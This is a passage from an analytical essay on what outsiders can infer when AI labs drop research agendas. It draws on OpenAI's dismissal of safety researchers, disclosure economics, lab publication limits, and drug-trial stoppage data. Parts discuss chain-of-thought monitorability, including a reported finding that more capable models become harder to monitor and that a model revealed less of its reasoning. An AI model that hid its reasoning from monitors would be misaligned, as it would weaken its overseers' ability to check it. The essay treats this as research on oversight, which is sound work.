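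On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI later opened an inquiry into the leak, and its security staff asked Korbak, Balesni and a third researcher, Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages to write to Greenblatt on the app Signal. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three researchers.

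The researchers said they were given different reasons. Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited the way he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". According to The Indian Express (2026), Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the company's only stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

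All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. Korbak and Balesni believe OpenAI dismissed them because of their safety work. OpenAI's research leaders replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, they wrote that the inquiry had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, but did not say what it was. They denied that the decisions were about raising safety concerns and said OpenAI was still investing significant resources in monitorability.

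Outsiders do not know whether any of the three broke the rules or whether their advocacy influenced the decision. Both could be true, since a company may enforce a rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 29 October twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal.

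### What happened to monitorability at OpenAI

There is no good evidence that OpenAI dropped its research on monitorability. On 10 November it published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, in which Pachocki and colleagues (2026) examined how much models can do without writing out their reasoning and how far they can control what they write. They concluded that as models become more capable, they will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought, though they called both measures imperfect. Korbak is listed as an author, with a note that he did the work while at OpenAI. Much of the study must therefore have been under way before he left, so it is only weak evidence that the research continued afterwards.

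OpenAI's later proposals are better evidence of continued interest. On 22 November Pachocki called for companies to agree on limits that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models, but he did not say what the first limit should be (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea and proposed basing the first limit on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

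This is close to what the dismissed researchers wanted, but Balesni's proposal would have ruled out certain designs, whereas Pachocki's would limit how far companies can go before monitoring improves. OpenAI could support Pachocki's proposal and still build models that write down less of their reasoning. The company may have kept the research agenda and rejected the commitment that some of its researchers had drawn from it, but outsiders have not seen such a decision.

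Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI at least did not cut METR off. In November it signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted its promise of "deep access" to internal systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

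### How far to trust the stated reasons

OpenAI's denial that it punished the researchers for their advocacy is very weak evidence, because the company would deny a false charge and, as Understanding AI pointed out, would also have strong reasons to deny a true one. Its professed support for monitorability is equally weak evidence. thezvi observed in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI would have endorsed the researchers' recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them. He also accepted that a company can have legal and ethical reasons for not publishing what it knows about former staff, so OpenAI's vagueness is only slight evidence against it.

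People who leave a lab also have an interest in how their departure is explained. A researcher accused of mishandling secrets will find it easier to get another job if others believe he was dismissed for raising safety concerns. A team leader whose project disappointed might prefer to blame a lack of compute. Both may be sincere, because people easily believe explanations that reflect well on them. The three dismissed researchers say they received no written explanation, which might have corrected their own.

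Some departing employees give up money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company. That is good evidence that he had sincerely lost confidence in its leaders. But it is not evidence about whether any research agenda worked, because he was not judging that.

Statements that hurt the speaker are more informative. OpenAI had little to gain commercially by reporting that its new flagship model was harder to monitor, and Wang volunteered that she had opened a sensitive email. Outsiders can rely on these facts more than on either side's account of motives, and OpenAI's report bears directly on the agenda. A student deciding whether to work on chain-of-thought monitoring has more reason to worry about Astra's results than about the dismissals.

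### Why a political ending can still be evidence

Even if outsiders could establish that an agenda ended for purely political reasons, its ending could still be evidence about the research. Poor results can cost a team political support without anyone mentioning them. The team finds it harder to defend its budget, and executives who once supported it may stop doing so. The person who finally takes its compute may know nothing about the research and care only that nobody important will object.

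A safety team can also make enemies because its work succeeds. If its monitor works, the team may keep finding problems that delay launches, which would not happen with a useless monitor.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much this matters. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 80% of failing agendas and 20% of working ones get bad results, and that an agenda is equally likely to fail or work. Suppose also that labs never stop an agenda because of its results, but only when its team loses an internal dispute.

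| How often teams lose disputes | Failing agendas ended | Working agendas ended | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an ended agenda works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% with bad results, 20% otherwise | 44% | 26% | 1.7 | 37% |
| 35% whatever the results | 35% | 35% | 1 | 50% |
| 20% with bad results, 50% otherwise | 26% | 44% | 0.6 | 63% |

Every ending in the table is political, but news of one can raise, lower or not change an outsider's confidence in the agenda, depending on whether research results affect who wins. An outsider can look for signs of this, such as whether the team lost its compute before it had any results, and whether teams with better results but equally unpopular leaders kept their compute. Even then, the company may give a neutral explanation that hides doubts about the research, as has happened in drug development.

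The signs mostly suggest that results played a small part in the decision to end Superalignment. The team closed early in its programme, after a boardroom fight that had nothing to do with its experiments, and Leike took the agenda to a competitor. But nobody outside OpenAI knows what its leaders thought of the early results, and better results might have won the team more compute. A likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.2 against the agenda allows for that possibility. It would lower a 50% estimate that the agenda works to about 45%.

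## What silence and selective publication do to the signal

When OpenAI's leaders closed the Superalignment team, they did not say publicly what they made of its early results. Labs often explain even less when they end an agenda. Economists have studied how to interpret this kind of silence since the early 1980s, and their results support reading it as an admission of failed research only under conditions that AI labs rarely meet. In some cases, silence should make an outsider more confident in the agenda.

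### Why silence can mean the worst news

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it to buyers at no cost. The seller may keep quiet but cannot lie, and the buyers know that the seller knows the product's quality. Both economists concluded that if the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the product is of the lowest possible quality.

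The same reasoning applies to a lab. Suppose its private results are equally likely to have any grade from 1 to 5, where 5 is the grade it would most like outsiders to believe they have. Outsiders at first assume that a silent lab's results have the average grade, 3.

1. Labs with a 4 or 5 publish, because proof earns them a better opinion than silence does.
2. Outsiders notice that only labs with a 1, 2 or 3 are silent, and lower their estimate for silent labs to 2. Labs with a 3 now gain by publishing.
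3. The remaining silent labs have a 1 or a 2, so outsiders lower their estimate to 1.5, and labs with a 2 publish.
4. Only labs with a 1 have nothing to gain from publishing. Outsiders who hear nothing conclude that the grade is 1.

Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, illustrates the problem using the example of a company selling shares to the public. Its officers present an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast reviewed by well-known bankers and an impressive demonstration of new technology. All of this may be accurate, but an investor should still ask what else the officers could have shown but didn't.

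Outsiders need to know what a lab wants them to believe before they can infer anything from its silence. If unravelling were complete, silence would imply the news that is worst for the lab, which may be good news about the agenda. Suppose a lab wants people to believe that it drops safety research only for sound scientific reasons. It would be glad to prove that an agenda fails, and embarrassed to admit that it dropped a working one to save money. Every such lab with proof of failure would publish it, so outsiders should infer from silence that the agenda works. A lab that has told regulators to rely on the method would rather prove that it works, so its silence would indicate failure.

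### When a lab may have nothing to report

In 1985 the accounting researcher Ronald Dye changed one assumption, allowing that a manager may have no news and be unable to prove that to investors. In his model, managers with bad news can keep quiet and pass for managers with no news.

Suppose that 50 of 100 labs never ran the decisive experiment. Outsiders have no reason to think these 50 agendas are better or worse than average, so they give them a 3. The other 50 labs have results, ten at each grade. If the 20 labs with a 1 or 2 stay silent, the average for all 70 silent labs is:

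(50 × 3 + 20 × 1.5) / 70 ≈ 2.6

A lab with a result of 2 does better by staying silent, since outsiders will estimate its result at 2.6, while a lab with a 3 does better by publishing, so unravelling stops there. If only ten of the 100 labs had no results, outsiders would put a silent lab at about 1.7, and the labs with a 2 would publish too. The more likely it is that a lab has nothing to report, the less outsiders can infer from its silence and the more bad news labs can hide.

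In Dye's model, outsiders cannot tell whether a silent firm has anything to disclose. The model suits research agendas well, because a lab may stop work on one before running the decisive experiment. A secrecy policy adopted in advance, like MIRI's, also makes silence weaker evidence of bad results.

### How well AI labs fit the assumptions

Outsiders sometimes know that a lab has results, for example when it has announced a large project and kept a team on it for years. Often they know only that a few people were working on something, and they may not even know that the lab has stopped.

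Unlike the seller in Grossman and Milgrom's models, who can prove everything that matters to the buyer, a lab can prove only some of what it knows. Google DeepMind's team tested sparse autoencoders on an openly released model, so outsiders can repeat the work, but they could not do so with a closed model. No lab can easily prove why it stopped. A company that drops an agenda to save money can accurately report a poor result and let readers assume that was why it stopped.

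Publishing also has drawbacks for a lab. Researchers have to clean up half-finished work on a project their managers no longer care about, and competitors may learn from it. If these drawbacks are large enough, labs with moderately good news keep quiet along with those that have bad news. A lab may even want to hide a success to avoid the demands people would make if they knew about it. If OpenAI had proved in 2023 that its text watermark worked well, teachers and regulators would have had a stronger case for insisting that it release the tool.

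The assumption about motives causes the most trouble. A furnace seller wants buyers to think the furnace is good, but it is much harder to say what a lab wants outsiders to think about research it has just dropped. Its communications staff may want to avoid any suggestion of failure, while its researchers would like credit for an honest negative result. Its investors may be happy to hear that the money is going to products.

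### How silence changes the chance of failure

Outsiders don't need the full theory if they can estimate how often labs explain each kind of abandonment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that labs abandon 100 agendas, 40 because they found that the agenda fails and 60 for reasons unrelated to the evidence, although the agenda works. An outsider who knows only that a lab has abandoned an agenda should put its chance of failure at 40%.

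Suppose labs abandon 40 failed agendas and 60 working ones. If they explain half of the failures and a tenth of the working agendas, 20 failures and 54 working agendas remain unexplained, so the chance that an unexplained agenda failed is 20 out of 74, or about 27%. If they instead explain a tenth of the failures and half of the working agendas, the chance is 36 out of 66, or about 55%.

| Share of failures that labs explain | Share of other cases that labs explain | Unexplained failures | Unexplained working agendas | Chance that an unexplained agenda fails |
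|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | A tenth | 20 | 54 | 27% |
| A quarter | A quarter | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| A tenth | Half | 36 | 30 | 55% |

The likelihood ratio for silence is the share of failures that labs leave unexplained divided by the share of other cases they leave unexplained. It is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, in the first row and 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, in the last. An outsider multiplies the odds of failure by this ratio after accounting for the abandonment itself.

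Silence is nearly useless as evidence when labs rarely explain why they abandon an agenda. Suppose they explained 5% of failures and 1% of other cases. An explanation would then be five times as likely after a failure, but silence would be almost equally likely either way (95% versus 99%), so it would lower the chance of failure only from 40% to 39%. Outsiders can learn much from a missing explanation only if they had good reason to expect one.

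The explanations labs publish can be more misleading than their silence. In both the first and last rows of the table, 40% of abandoned agendas are failures. Someone who estimated that rate from published explanations alone would get 77% in the first row, where 20 of the 26 explained cases are failures, and 12% in the last.

It is hard to say which row is closest to reality. Announcing a reorganisation is easy and commits the company to nothing, which favours the last row. But researchers can publish a paper on a negative result and rarely on a budget cut, which favours the first. I expect the first row to apply mainly where researchers control publication and the method has little to do with the company's products. The last row is more likely where the communications department writes the explanation.

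### Whether people are sceptical enough

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling with a game much like the five-grade example. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. A second player, the receiver, then guessed the number. The sender earned more when the guess was high, and the receiver earned more when it was accurate.

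Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Because receivers knew that the sender had seen the number, theory predicts instead that every sender with a 2 or more will reveal it and that receivers will guess 1 whenever they hear nothing. How much senders withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers guessed too high when the sender was silent, unless they had repeated feedback.

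Such generosity encourages silence. If 1s and 2s are equally common and senders hide them all, the average hidden number is 1.5. A receiver who guesses 2 overestimates by half a point on average, but a sender with a 1 gains a full point by hiding it. Senders who correctly predict that guess have no reason to start disclosing these numbers.

Outsiders judging AI labs get very little feedback. A foundation may wait years to learn whether a silent lab had bad results, and often never learns, so it has few chances to correct a habit of trusting too much. But the experiment was simpler than the real problem in two ways. The sender always knew the number, whereas a lab may have nothing to report, in which case a generous guess can be right. Everyone also knew which numbers the sender wanted to hide, whereas an outsider suspicious of a silent lab still has to decide whether to suspect that the agenda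 failed or that the lab dropped something that worked.

### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI reportedly hold back

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy intended to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that some papers faced a six-month embargo and researchers needed several approvals.

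Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports the researchers' claim that the company held back both studies in which Google's models performed worse and research exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A company that only wanted to look better than its rivals would have published the research on OpenAI's models, so managers must have had other concerns too, perhaps about provoking a competitor.

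All three articles draw on the Financial Times, so they count as one report, though one with seven sources. If it is right, outsiders should allow for the embargo as well as the usual research delays before reading anything into a missing DeepMind paper. The rules did not stop every unflattering result, since DeepMind's interpretability team had published its disappointing work on sparse autoencoders only days earlier. But that work concerned a research tool, while the withheld studies concerned the models that Google sells, so outsiders can expect DeepMind to be more candid about a failed interpretability method than about a weakness in its products.

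In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four people, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. The article's opening, quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, includes the company's reply that it had only expanded the team's scope. Tom Cunningham was one of those who left. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* says his farewell message described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI.

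Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* also describes a memo that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent shortly after Cunningham left. Kwon wrote that OpenAI should still talk about hard subjects but should also "build solutions", because it was putting AI into the world and people expected it to take responsibility for the outcomes. The memo is better evidence than the anonymous complaints because it comes from management. It supports the claim that OpenAI wanted more from its economists than research on problems, but it does not show that anyone blocked a particular paper.

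An economist who had worked with OpenAI told Wired, again anonymously, that the company was publishing more and more work that glorified its own technology. If that is true, a reader who finds five reassuring papers from OpenAI about jobs, and no worrying ones, should be only slightly reassured. The researchers may have done all five carefully, but the reader would have seen much the same papers if the team had also found serious harm.

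### What staff and outside evaluators may say

A company's silence would matter less if its staff could speak freely. In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* quotes their view that the companies hold much non-public information about their systems' limitations and how well their safeguards work. The signatories also said that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, which many AI risks do not involve.

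OpenAI had used non-disparagement terms, in which departing staff promised not to criticise the company. It published its whistleblowing policy after these terms became public. In the summer of 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative said in *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* that no other frontier company had published its own.

A similar dispute began at Google DeepMind in October 2026, when two researchers who had resigned over Google's military work revealed that their British contracts barred them from criticising the company for life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, which follows a Washington Post report, says a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A few days later Google said it had removed the restriction on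 former employees from contracts for new hires. Existing contracts did not change, and NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that current staff wanted the clause removed from those too.

British law voids a non-disparagement clause where it would prevent a protected disclosure, which covers matters such as crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health and safety. A researcher who thinks her employer gave up on a promising method too soon would probably struggle to qualify. She can safely praise the decision but may be afraid to criticise it, so outsiders should not assume a consensus when several former colleagues defend the decision and nobody attacks it.

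Dismissals can also silence people whose contracts are less strict. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 warned that their former colleagues were becoming afraid to speak, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI disputes their account of the dismissals, but employees who believe that account will keep quiet even if it is false.

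Outside evaluators might fill some of the gap, since they can see a lab's evidence without being on its payroll, though they still depend on the lab for access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what evaluators working inside the companies could publish. Both had promised evaluators editorial independence the month before. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over whole reports but did redact confidential information.

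When the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They said that the redactions and OpenAI's comments had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said that how they wrote and edited the report was influenced by a worry that companies might stop inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. They deserve credit for admitting this, and readers should assume that other evaluators feel the same pressure.

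OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. This is useful because, in Dye's model, people can hide bad news when nobody else knows whether they have any news. A disclosed redaction proves that the company has something and chose to withhold it. Readers still have to work out whether it was a trade secret or an embarrassment. Reuters' sources noted that the two can overlap, because what a lab regards as its intellectual property may be what others need to judge a model's risk.

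### Hidden failures and hidden successes

A lab may withhold negative results to protect its reputation or positive results to protect its profits. Both leave a gap in the published record, and an outsider who assumes that all missing results are negative will be wrong about the positive ones.

Hidden successes are much more likely when outsiders know only that a lab has stopped publishing. Suppose a team finds a way to monitor a model that also makes it cheaper to run. The company will want to keep using the method and may not want rivals to have it, so the papers stop while the work continues. If outsiders confirm that the work itself has ended, a hidden success becomes less plausible, because companies rarely give up a method that makes them money.

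As an invented example, suppose labs stop publishing on 100 research agendas. They have stopped work on 60, of which 24 work, and are secretly continuing the other 40, of which 36 work. An outsider who knows only that publication has stopped should give an agenda a 60% chance of working, but should lower that to 40% after learning from a former employee that the lab has shut the project down. It is therefore worth finding out whether the work has stopped before interpreting the lack of papers.

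### Research stopped because of what it found

Some companies have stopped successful research because they did not like the findings. In 1980, for example, the tobacco company Philip Morris hired the psychologist Victor DeNoble to study nicotine in rats. He and his colleague Paul Mele found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine, a standard sign that a drug is rewarding. A scientific journal accepted a paper from them in 1983, but the company made them withdraw it. In April 1984 the company closed their laboratory.

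DeNoble told this story to a committee of the US Congress in April 1994, and testified that the company had worried about how the research would look in lawsuits. Two weeks earlier, the head of Philip Morris's American business had told the same committee that he believed nicotine was not addictive. DeNoble was a former employee with a grievance, but the withdrawn paper supports his account. William Corrigall and Kathleen Coen, in Toronto, confirmed that the method worked in 1989, when they published experiments in which rats readily gave themselves nicotine.

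When Philip Morris shut its nicotine laboratory in 1984, it had private evidence that the research was succeeding. That evidence probably drove the decision, since the company did not want the research to succeed. An outsider who knew only that a rich company had closed the laboratory, and who assumed it wanted good results, would have wrongly concluded that the work had failed.

Meta's Project Mercury is a more recent but much less certain case. In November 2025, lawyers for American school districts suing Meta and other social media companies described the 2020 study in an unredacted court filing. They alleged that Meta and the survey firm Nielsen had studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week, and that these people reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the filing, Meta then cancelled further work and said internally that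 negative media coverage of the company had tainted the findings, although some of its researchers thought the results were valid.

Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, argued that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they gave it up, which would not show the effect of the platform itself. This objection is reasonable, because participants always know whether they have stopped using Facebook. DeNoble's tobacco research did not have this problem because its subjects were rats. But Meta could have foreseen the flaw before it began the study. The allegations cannot settle the main question, which is whether Meta would have cancelled the project over the same flaw if people had felt worse without Facebook. The school districts' lawyers also published selectively, since they chose which of Meta's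 internal messages to quote.

Both projects were trying to measure a harm. A lab usually welcomes success when it is building a useful tool, but a working method for finding out whether its own product does damage may bring very unwelcome news. Suppose half of the projects with a working method find harm, and the company stops 60% of those but only 10% of the ones with reassuring results. It then stops 35% of all projects with a working method. If it also stops 35% of those whose method fails, the likelihood ratio is 1, and outsiders can't learn anything about whether a method works from the fact that the project was stopped.

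Outsiders can still learn something about the harm. Among projects whose method worked, six in seven of those that were stopped had found harm, compared with half overall. These numbers are invented too, but the same reasoning could apply when an AI company ends a study of job losses or of how often its models deceive users. A foundation that hears about this has more reason to pay for an independent study of the same question.

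## How often stopped projects had failed: evidence from drug development

Most of the likelihood ratios so far have used invented numbers, because nobody keeps a list of the research agendas that AI labs have dropped. Drug development has something close to such a list. Companies and universities list their clinical trials in public registries, and when they stop one early, they usually say why. Researchers have counted these stated reasons and, in one case, compared them with evidence from outside the trials.

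### The reasons sponsors give

ClinicalTrials.gov, the registry of the US National Library of Medicine, lets a trial's sponsor explain in up to 160 characters why the trial stopped. One team sorted about 3,100 of these explanations by hand and found a clearly negative outcome in only 10.8%. Another team, Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024), later trained a language model on the hand-sorted explanations and used it to classify the 28,561 trials that had stopped early by November 2021, in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*.

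The most common reason for stopping was low enrolment, which accounted for 36.67% of the trials. Negative results, such as signs that the treatment did not work, accounted for 7.6%, and safety problems or side effects for 3.38%. By the sponsors' account, only about one stopped trial in nine had produced evidence against the treatment.

The language model scored between 0.70 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect, on 1,675 further explanations that people had also labelled. The score depended on whose labels the researchers used, and the people often disagreed with each other. But the model recognised low enrolment very reliably, and its errors are unlikely to hide a majority of trials with openly negative results.

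### Checking the reasons against genetic evidence

A drug usually acts on a particular protein, called its target, and its developer hopes that changing what the protein does will treat the disease. Geneticists can partly test this idea without the drug. For example, if people born with an unusual version of the gene for that protein are more likely to have the disease, the target has genetic support. Drugs with genetic support tend to get further through clinical trials, so this support is a sign that the target is right, and it doesn't depend on the sponsor's stated reason for stopping a trial.

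Stopped trials were less likely than other trials to have genetic support for their targets, with an odds ratio of 0.73. For trials that stopped because of negative results, the odds ratio was 0.61. These ratios don't measure the odds that a drug works.

Suppose 20% of ordinary trials have genetic support, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio for stopped trials, 0.73, gives odds of about 0.18, so about 15% of stopped trials would have support. For trials that stopped because of negative results, the odds ratio of 0.61 gives odds of about 0.15, or about 13%.

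Razuvayevskaya and colleagues also found weaker support among trials whose sponsors had cited low enrolment, or business or administrative reasons. They had not expected this for enrolment, because a shortage of patients has no obvious connection to whether a drug has the right target. They suggested that some sponsors had lacked confidence in the treatment, whatever reason they reported. Trials stopped because of COVID-19 did not have weaker support, which fits this explanation, since the pandemic disrupted trials of both good and bad drugs.

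The paper's figures imply that most of the shortfall in support among stopped trials comes from those that stopped for apparently neutral reasons. If only the trials with openly negative results or safety problems had weak support, the odds ratio for all stopped trials would be about 0.93 with the same 20% baseline, even if the safety cases had no support at all. The actual odds ratio was 0.73.

A cruder calculation gives an idea of how many doubts the neutral reasons might hide. If stopped trials were a mixture of ordinary trials and trials as weakly supported as the openly negative ones, the weakly supported share would be:

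(20 − 15.4) / (20 − 13.2) ≈ 0.68

That is about two thirds of all stopped trials, compared with the 11% whose sponsors reported negative results or safety problems. The true share of hidden failures is probably much lower, because any reason other than failure that makes weakly supported trials stop more often would inflate this estimate.

This pattern could appear even if sponsors did not lie. Doctors may be slow to refer patients to a trial if they find its rationale weak, and a company may recruit at fewer hospitals if it doubts the drug. The trial would then have a real shortage of patients, caused partly by doubts about the drug's prospects. An outsider judging only the drug does not need to know whether the sponsor hid its doubts or the doubts caused the shortage.

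It would matter more if the mix of diseases explained the pattern. Trials for diseases with few known genetic links might also find it harder to recruit, for unrelated reasons. Among trials with negative results, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues analysed cancer and other diseases separately and found weaker genetic support in both groups. The mix of diseases could still explain the pattern among trials stopped for enrolment problems.

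Genetic support is also only a proxy for whether a drug works. About a third of the drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2021 lacked it. A drug aimed at the right target can still fail because it never reaches the right tissue or harms another organ. The genetic evidence is good reason to doubt that neutral explanations for stopping a project are always neutral, but it does not show whether any particular drug would have worked.

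### What stopped trials leave behind

Yerunkar, Carlisle and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov*, sorted 367 terminated trials by hand according to why they were stopped. All the trials had links to university medical centres in Germany or California and had enrolled at least one participant. Sponsors gave scientific reasons for stopping 22% of the trials and other reasons for 66%, with low enrolment accounting for 48%. They gave no reason for 10%, and their reasons for the rest were too vague to classify.

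Trials stopped for scientific reasons had not always failed. Four stopped because the treatment was already showing a benefit, and 23 because of evidence from elsewhere. Yerunkar and colleagues warned that "slow accrual", the usual phrase for low enrolment, can hide early signs that a treatment is too toxic or does little good. A reader cannot tell these cases from ordinary recruitment problems using registry entries alone.

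Sponsors reported results less often for terminated trials than for completed ones. In Germany, they reported results for 35% of terminated trials and 78% of completed ones. In California, the figures were 72% and 87%.

The gap in California came entirely from journals, where researchers had published results from 32% of terminated trials and 79% of completed ones. Terminated trials were more likely than completed ones to have summary results in the registry, ClinicalTrials.gov (62% versus 44%). The registry requires sponsors of terminated trials to submit results in a standard form if anyone enrolled. Someone who read only journals would therefore miss many stopped trials whose results were publicly available.

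Some of the missing results would have been of little use, because trials that ended for non-scientific reasons had a median of 14 participants, too few to learn much about most treatments. Many of these sponsors were like a lab that stops before running its decisive experiment, so their failure to report results is weak evidence that the results were bad.

### Why failed drugs look different from stopped trials

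Studies of failed drugs show almost the opposite. *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes* (Ovics, Regev and colleagues, 2020) summarises Harrison's analysis of drugs that failed between 2013 and 2015. The analysis covers failures from phase II trials, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works, up to the application for approval. Of the 174 failures with a stated reason, 52% were due to lack of efficacy and 24% to safety. Companies cited strategic reasons for 15%, commercial ones for 6% and operational ones for 3%.

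Another 44 failures had no stated reason. Even if none of them involved efficacy or safety, those two causes would still account for about 61% of all 218 failures.

Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, found much the same over a longer period. Across 36 partly overlapping datasets from 1963 to 2016, biological reasons, mostly efficacy and safety, accounted for an average of 77% of failures. Several of the researchers belong to organisations that promote or develop alternatives to animal testing, and a high share of biological failures helps their case that animal tests predict poorly. But the researchers counted undisclosed reasons as non-biological, which would tend to lower that share.

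The two kinds of study disagree largely because one counts trials and the other counts drug programmes. A trial is one experiment, whereas a programme is the whole effort to develop a drug for a particular disease and may include many trials. If a trial runs to its planned end and shows that the drug does not work, the registry lists it as completed, even if the company then drops the drug. Krieger notes that only a small fraction of companies' announcements that they are discontinuing a drug come after a trial has ended early.

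Suppose a company runs 100 programmes with three trials each. It stops 24 of the 300 trials early, 20 for lack of patients and four because of bad results. It later drops 60 programmes, 45 because the drugs proved ineffective or unsafe and 15 for strategic reasons. Within the same company, bad results then explain one in six stopped trials but three in four dropped programmes.

The share of trials stopped for lack of efficacy also depends on the types of trial counted. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* (Huo, Ai and colleagues, 2021) covers 312 discontinued trials in China's drug registry. The most common reason was a commercial or strategic decision (26.9%), followed by lack of efficacy (22.4%). Nearly a third of the trials were bioequivalence studies, which are designed to test whether two versions of a medicine behave alike in the body,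 not whether the medicine works.

Reasons to do with the drug itself made up 46% of those given for ending trials that had begun to enrol people, compared with 16% for trials that had not enrolled anyone. Ninety of the 312 trials restarted after they had officially ended.

| Source | What it counts | Ended because of evidence about the treatment | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | 28,561 trials that stopped early | About 11% | Low enrolment, 37% |
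| Yerunkar and colleagues | 367 terminated university trials | 22% | Low enrolment, 48% |
| Huo and colleagues | 312 discontinued trials in China | 29% | Commercial or strategic decisions, 27% |
| Harrison, as reported by Ovics and colleagues | 174 failed drug programmes | 76% | Strategic reasons, 15% |
| Filipova and colleagues | 36 sets of data on failed drugs | 77% | All other reasons, about 24% |

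### A rough likelihood ratio for dropped drugs

An AI lab's research agenda is more like a drug programme than a single trial, and the programme figures are good enough to calculate a rough likelihood ratio. Filipova and colleagues estimate that about 91% of drugs that entered human trials in the 2010s failed to reach the market. If 77% of those failures were biological, then of every 100 drugs, nine reached the market, 70 failed for biological reasons and companies dropped 21 for other reasons.

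A drug counts as working here if it would win approval after full testing. If the 21 were no better or worse than the others, companies dropped all the drugs that did not work and about 21% of those that did. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.21, or about 4.8. Learning that a company has dropped a drug would lower the drug's chance of working from about 11% to less than 3%.

Two of the assumptions probably bias this estimate in opposite directions. If companies that gave neutral reasons often had doubts about their drugs, the 21 drugs were worse than average, so companies dropped fewer working drugs and the ratio should be higher. But some of the 70 biological failures may have been good drugs that companies tested at the wrong dose or on the wrong patients, which would make the ratio lower.

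### How rival companies respond

When a company drops a drug, its rivals have a lot of money at stake and are unusually well informed for outsiders. Krieger followed more than 10,000 projects in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014 to see what companies did after a rival gave up. He counted two drugs as sharing a technology if they acted on the same biological target in the same way, and as sharing a market if they treated the same disease. He compared projects in the six months after news of a rival's exit with other projects for the same disease that had been in phase II for as long.

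Companies dropped their own projects more often after a rival dropped one that used the same technology. Krieger puts the increase in the exit rate at 23%, although the coefficient he reports corresponds to about 32%. The exit rate rose by 109% when the rival's drug was also for the same disease, but by only 17% when it was for a different one.

A rival's failure with a different technology had no clear effect on average. But where few companies were competing to treat the disease, such a failure made the remaining companies more likely to continue, presumably because they could hope for a larger share of the market.

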